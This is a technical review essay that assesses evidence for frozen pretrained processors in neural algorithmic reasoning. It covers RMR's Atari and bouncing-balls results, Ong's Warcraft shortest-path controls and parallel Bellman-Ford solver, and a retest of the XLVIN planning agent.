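The change is appropriate because the 2022 paper never varies the amount of pixel data. A test of data efficiency would train both models on, for example, a tenth, a quarter and all of the frames, and check whether RMR's lead grows as the number of frames falls. It would also test the bottleneck argument, which concerns scarce data. The existing results show that RMR does slightly better with the same frames, but not how many frames it could save.

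RMR also uses data that the baseline doesn't get. Each Atari processor first learns from memory recordings of the 96 episodes that Agent57 played of that game. These recordings may be easy to collect on an emulator, but a full count of the data each method needs should include them.

The evidence for data efficiency in this line of work comes from the earlier planning agent, which Veličković and Blundell cite when they claim data efficiency for their blueprint. Deac and colleagues restricted the agent's training data, allowing only ten recorded attempts on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The agent with the frozen processor scored 199 out of a possible 200, the same agent without a planning component scored 105, and ATreeC, which plans with predicted single-number rewards and values, scored 117. In a spacecraft-landing task with 250 attempts, the scores were 99, 91 and 84, in the same order.

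They also compared the agents on four Atari games with a limit of one million observed transitions. The agent with the frozen processor learned faster at first on all four, although the simpler agent caught up on Enduro. These experiments show that a frozen processor can help when data are scarce. But the agent learned from rewards and its processor had learned a planning algorithm, so the size of the benefit doesn't indicate how much a frozen processor helps in RMR.

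### Generalisation

RMR was tested on episodes not used in training. On Atari, these came from the same games and the same 32 policies as in training, so they are a fair test of whether the encoder had memorised its training frames, but not of how well it performs in new situations.

The transfer experiment tested whether the processor, but not the encoder, could be reused across games. For every combination of games, a new encoder learned from frames of the game it would be tested on.

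An obvious test for bouncing balls would be to change the number of balls, as earlier work had done. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (2018) introduced a network that finds objects in video and models their effects on each other. After training on four balls, the network had to predict scenes with six to eight. It remained clearly better than the alternatives, while a standard recurrent network that had learned four balls reasonably well did much worse on the larger scenes.

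The network in that experiment normally weights the influence of each ball on the others. A version without these weights did just as well on four balls but worse on six to eight, probably because every additional ball adds another term to the sum of influences, so the total can grow beyond anything seen in training. A message passing processor like RMR's could have the same problem if it adds up its messages, even though its structure accepts any number of balls. *R-SQAIR* (2019) also trained another model on four balls and tested it on six to eight, and found that modelling the relations between balls helped more in the crowded scenes.

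RMR would have been well suited to such a test. Its processor learns from simulated coordinates, so it could train on scenes with 20 balls before the encoder received any video with more than ten.

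## Do the gains come from the algorithm the processor has learned?

The processor P may improve the encoder because it has learned the rules of a particular game. It may also help because it has learned patterns common to all Atari games, such as that most bytes stay the same and counters usually change by one. Or it may help simply because it is frozen, regardless of what its weights contain.

There is a plausible mechanism for that last possibility. The Atari test evaluates only the encoder. If P is trainable, it may learn part of the prediction task, and what it learns is lost when the researchers discard it. If P is fixed, the encoder has to adapt more, so more of what the network learns ends up in the encoder, where the probe can read it.

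The message passing structure alone cannot explain RMR's lead, because the baseline has the same structure. It could still explain much of both networks' scores.

RMR and its baseline differ in two ways at once, in P's starting weights and in whether P can train. That makes four possible combinations, and Veličković and colleagues compare only two of them:

| | P frozen | P free to train |
|---|---|---|
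| P pretrained | RMR | missing |
| P starts from random weights | missing | baseline |

A frozen random processor would show how much freezing does by itself. If it beat the baseline about as often as RMR does, P's pretraining would be irrelevant. Training the pretrained processor with the rest of the model would show whether the learned weights have to stay frozen or are just a good starting point. The transfer results can't replace these controls, because a processor pretrained on the wrong game would do equally well whether the gains came from freezing alone or from learning how the console works in general.

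Euan Ong ran both controls on a different image task in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning* (2023). The study is a Cambridge undergraduate dissertation that the university's Computer Laboratory published as a technical report.

### Differentiable solvers and the Warcraft task

The task comes from research on differentiable solvers, the main alternative to pretrained processors. A differentiable solver runs an exact algorithm on a network's estimates, but it is hard to get a useful gradient through the algorithm. If one square of a map becomes slightly harder to cross, the easiest path usually stays the same. If the square becomes a little harder still, the path suddenly switches to another route. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to improve the estimates.

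In 2019, Marin Vlastelica and colleagues dealt with this by running the exact algorithm in the forward pass and using an approximate gradient in the backward pass. Other researchers replace the algorithm with a smooth approximation. Bellman-Ford needs neither method if its output is a distance rather than a path, because it uses only additions and minimums. If the shortest path to a square has a total weight of 6, adding 0.1 to the weight of a square on that path raises the total to 6.1, so the gradient is informative.

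Vlastelica and colleagues tested their method on terrain maps from the video game Warcraft II. Each map is an image of a tile grid. Each type of terrain has its own number for how hard it is to cross, which the network has to infer. The original task was to mark the path from the top left to the bottom right with the lowest total.

Ong changed this to finding the path with the lowest total weight from the top left to every tile. For each tile, the network picks which of the eight neighbours comes just before it on the path. Ong trained the networks on 10,000 maps of 12 by 12 tiles and tested them on new maps of that size and on maps of 18 by 18. A map counts as correct only if every tile is right, so a network that was right on 99% of tiles, with independent errors, would get only about 24% of the smaller maps right.

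The main networks all use the first layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network, to extract features for each tile, and all end with the same kind of decoder. They differ only in the module in between. For the solver, Ong used a directly differentiable Bellman-Ford with trainable layers on both sides, because real problems rarely come with the algorithm's output as a training label. Where a design choice was open, Ong generally chose the option more favourable to the pretrained processor.

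The task had two versions. One accepted any route with the lowest total weight. The other required the network to break ties by a fixed rule, preferring the neighbour to the east and then going clockwise. Bellman-Ford's distances don't determine that choice, so the second version tests what happens when the known algorithm only roughly fits the problem, which is where pretrained processors are supposed to be especially useful.

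### What the controls showed

The frozen pretrained processor clearly beat the frozen random one, so on this task freezing alone was not enough, and what the processor had learned mattered. But the pretrained processor did not clearly beat the exact solver on either version of the task or either map size. Under the bottleneck argument, it should have beaten the solver, because the solver received a single number for each cost and the processor received a long vector.

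Unfreezing the pretrained processor improved its results in every test. This goes against the usual advice to keep the processor frozen.

Ong also trained a graph network on the maps from random weights, the equivalent of RMR's baseline. It roughly matched the unfrozen pretrained processor when any optimal route was acceptable, and did substantially better on the harder version, where ties mattered. Pretraining therefore gave no clear advantage once the processor could train, and Ong concludes that it was harmful on the harder version.

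### Running many copies of the algorithm

Ong considered two explanations for the untrained network's success. It might have learned variants of Bellman-Ford that suited the task better, or learned to run several instances of the algorithm at once.

To test the second explanation, Ong built a solver that runs 64 copies of Bellman-Ford in parallel. Each distance and each tile cost becomes a list of 64 numbers, and the solver applies the usual update to each position separately. Trainable layers give every copy its own tile costs and starting distances. The copies don't exchange information while they run, and the algorithm itself has no trainable weights.

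This parallel solver did best overall. When any cheapest route was acceptable, it was level with the unfrozen pretrained processor on 12 by 12 maps and slightly ahead of the untrained network. On 18 by 18 maps it was far ahead of both. It was also much faster to train than the graph networks:

| Module between encoder and decoder | Where the algorithm comes from | Training time per pass over the data |
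|---|---|---|
| One exact solver | Written by hand | 9.2 seconds |
| 64 parallel solvers | Written by hand | 11.4 seconds |
| Frozen pretrained processor | Learned from random graphs | 42.5 seconds |
| Untrained graph network, free to learn | Any algorithm must be learned from the maps | 51.4 seconds |

The parallel solver also did well when ties mattered, although it received no information about tile positions. Ong found that some copies received realistic tile costs, while others received values that rose steadily across or down the map. The steadily rising values appeared only in the tie-breaking version. Ong suspects that the network used those copies to represent coordinates, so it could work out which neighbour lay to the east.

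Ong concludes that a single solver does badly because of an "ensembling bottleneck", meaning that it can run only one instance of the algorithm at a time. The experiment doesn't fully separate this explanation from the original idea, because 64 copies also receive 64 numbers instead of one. But the frozen processor worked on long vectors and still failed to beat the single solver, which suggests that more numbers alone are not enough.

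But the frozen processor had also learned Bellman-Ford on graphs of only 16 nodes, and a 12 by 12 map has 144. In tests on abstract graphs of 64 nodes, it already predicted the wrong previous node 4.4% of the time. It may have done badly on the maps because it imitated the algorithm poorly, rather than because it ran only one instance. Ong suggests training a processor to execute several instances at once, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

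The scalar bottleneck is also only part of what makes algorithms hard to learn. *Mind The Gap* (2025) points out that it doesn't fully explain why networks learn breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, more easily than depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up.

Veličković later co-authored a paper on the main findings with Ong and Huszár, *Parallelising Differentiable Algorithms Removes the Scalar Bottleneck*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2024. (ML Anthology, a bibliography, lists Pietro Lio as a fourth author.) Their abstract reports that the solver had a scalar bottleneck, which an unfrozen graph network relieved but frozen processors did not. They call the work a case study and offer the ensembling account as a hypothesis.

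### The planning agent on retest

The planning agent of Deac and colleagues is the main earlier evidence that frozen processors help. It is called XLVIN, for eXecuted Latent Value Iteration Network, and it chooses each move in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state s.
2. For every possible action a, a learned function T predicts the next state as s + T(s, a). Repeating this from each new state produces a tree of possible futures. A contrastive loss like C-SWM's keeps the predicted states close to the real ones.
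3. The frozen processor passes messages through the tree, imitating value iteration.
4. The agent picks an action using both s and the processor's output for the root of the tree.

When each action has a certain outcome, one step of value iteration is

V(s) ← max_a ( R(s, a) + γ V(s′) )

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9. An action that pays 1 and leads to a state worth 5 is worth 5.5, while one that pays nothing and leads to a state worth 7 is worth 6.3. The second is better, so V(s) becomes 6.3.

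XLVIN's reported gains were large when data were scarce, and Veličković and Blundell treat its lead over ATreeC as an example of the bottleneck's effect.

Ong found that XLVIN uses the processor in a way that pretraining had not prepared it for. The processor had learned to output the change in value produced by one step of value iteration, but XLVIN feeds this output back in as part of the input for the next step. Ong argues that the processor's behaviour might therefore be "no more meaningful than that of a randomly-initialised, frozen GNN" (graph neural network). This argument concerns what pretraining guarantees, though in the mazes where Deac and colleagues checked, the processor's output did contain almost everything about the true values. RMR's Atari processor avoids this particular problem because it predicts only one step.

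For the retest, Ong trained a new processor to output the values themselves and gave the agent the results for neighbouring states as well as the root. Ong trained each model 20 times on Acrobot and recorded 100 attempts per run. Ong compared models by the probability of improvement, the chance that a randomly chosen run of one model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the other. A value of 0.5 means neither model is more likely to score higher.

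When the agents made only one pass over each batch of data, as in the original training, XLVIN and its planner-free baseline performed indistinguishably. With ten passes, XLVIN outperformed the baseline with a probability of about 0.8, but it also has many more layers, which could explain the gain. When Ong removed only the processor, the full XLVIN outperformed the reduced version with a probability of 0.510, close to chance. The default network from a popular reinforcement learning library outperformed XLVIN with a probability of 0.728.

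So the gain on Acrobot probably came from the extra layers, not from planning. This also casts doubt on the earlier finding that crude training graphs improved XLVIN's Acrobot scores, because if removing the processor makes no difference, how it was trained should hardly matter. But Acrobot is a single, noisy task, and Ong did not repeat the CartPole experiment or have time to test Atari games, where a planner might be more useful.

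### Reconciling these results with RMR

The Warcraft results appear to contradict RMR's. A network trained from scratch outperformed a frozen pretrained processor on the Warcraft maps, but the frozen processor did better on bouncing balls and most Atari games. Both findings could be correct because the experiments differ in important ways.

One difference is the training signal. Each Warcraft map comes with the right answer for every tile, which gives more than a million labels over the 10,000 maps. A network can learn a shortest-path algorithm from these labels, so it has little need of pretraining. RMR's contrastive loss is much less informative about a game's rules, and a trainable processor can reduce this loss by tracking whatever is easy to predict, so a frozen processor has more to add. If this explanation is right, pretraining should also help on Warcraft when maps are scarce, but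 Ong reports that preliminary tests with less data mostly supported the original conclusions.

RMR's processors also had an easier task. The Atari processor handles 128 slots in both stages and runs for one step. Ong's processor moved from 16 nodes to 144 and ran for 45 steps, so small errors could build up far more.

The measurements also differ, since Ong scored the whole network's answers and the Atari probe scores only the encoder. Unfreezing P could improve a network's predictions but leave the encoder worse, if P did some of the processing the encoder would otherwise do. But this can't explain the bouncing-balls result, which was scored on the whole network's predicted frames.

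For the same reason, Ong's result for the frozen random processor may not carry over to Atari. A random module can't carry path costs across a map, so a network that depends on it will struggle. Predicting the next Atari frame is easier because most of the screen stays the same. If RMR keeps its skip connection in the second stage, the encoder's information can also bypass P. A random P might then do little harm, and freezing it might even help the encoder. Of the two missing controls, a frozen random P is more likely to change how RMR's Atari gains should be interpreted.

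The bouncing-balls comparison for RMR doesn't include a parallel solver. The only baseline that used coordinates had a single set of them, and that arrangement did poorly on Warcraft. A fairer baseline would run many copies of a differentiable physics simulator, each with its own estimated positions. The case for learning the processor is better on Atari, where no such solver is readily available. The console's program works on discrete bits, so it would need an approximate gradient or a smooth substitute.

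Ong's study also has weaknesses. It is one student's work, its image experiments use a single family of maps, and it gives the number of Warcraft runs per model as 5 in one place and 15 in another. But it has the full set of controls, so it is better suited than the RMR experiments to finding where a gain comes from.

### What later work adds

By 2026, researchers in the field were asking for this kind of comparison to be standard. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor*, He, Nerem and colleagues (2026) argue that every paper should name the benefit it seeks and identify whether that benefit comes from the algorithm's structure, the use of a neural network, or both. They also want authors to explain why they don't simply run the algorithm, and to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives, including differentiable solvers.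 They thank Veličković for feedback.

Veličković and colleagues conclude that RMR reduces the need to align abstract and natural inputs, protects against bottlenecks and has high potential for transfer. The design does reduce the need for alignment, but the baseline doesn't need paired data either. Their direct comparison for the bottleneck claim used only a single set of coordinates. Transfer did occur, but because controls are missing, it is unclear what the processors carried over.

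He and colleagues leave open whether a neural shortest-path pipeline can beat the method of Vlastelica and colleagues on the latter's Warcraft benchmark. Ong's results are a reason to doubt that a frozen processor could, but they don't settle the question because Ong changed the task and used a different solver. The position paper puts the parallel solver outside neural algorithmic reasoning because its procedure is fixed, not learned. That definition is reasonable, but the solver is still a competing method for someone who wants the shortest path.

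Simple encoders may partly explain weak results. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods use such encoders, and report that richer representations improve the performance of existing processors, though they worked on algorithmic tasks rather than images. Ong's frozen processor received its image features through a single linear layer, and might have done better with a more expressive one. RMR's first stage deliberately uses linear encoders so that P has to do the computation, so there may be a trade-off between making the processor learn the whole algorithm and giving it the most informative input.

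The more recent *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) reverses RMR's arrangement by freezing the vision model and training the reasoner. It takes differences between the pretrained vision model's vectors for demonstration examples to get a vector describing the transformation to perform. A trainable module then uses this vector to generate the output. The paper presents the system as a proof of concept. This design is attractive when a good vision model already exists but nobody can write down the algorithm, whereas RMR needs a known algorithm, or at least recordings of one at work, and trains its vision component from scratch.
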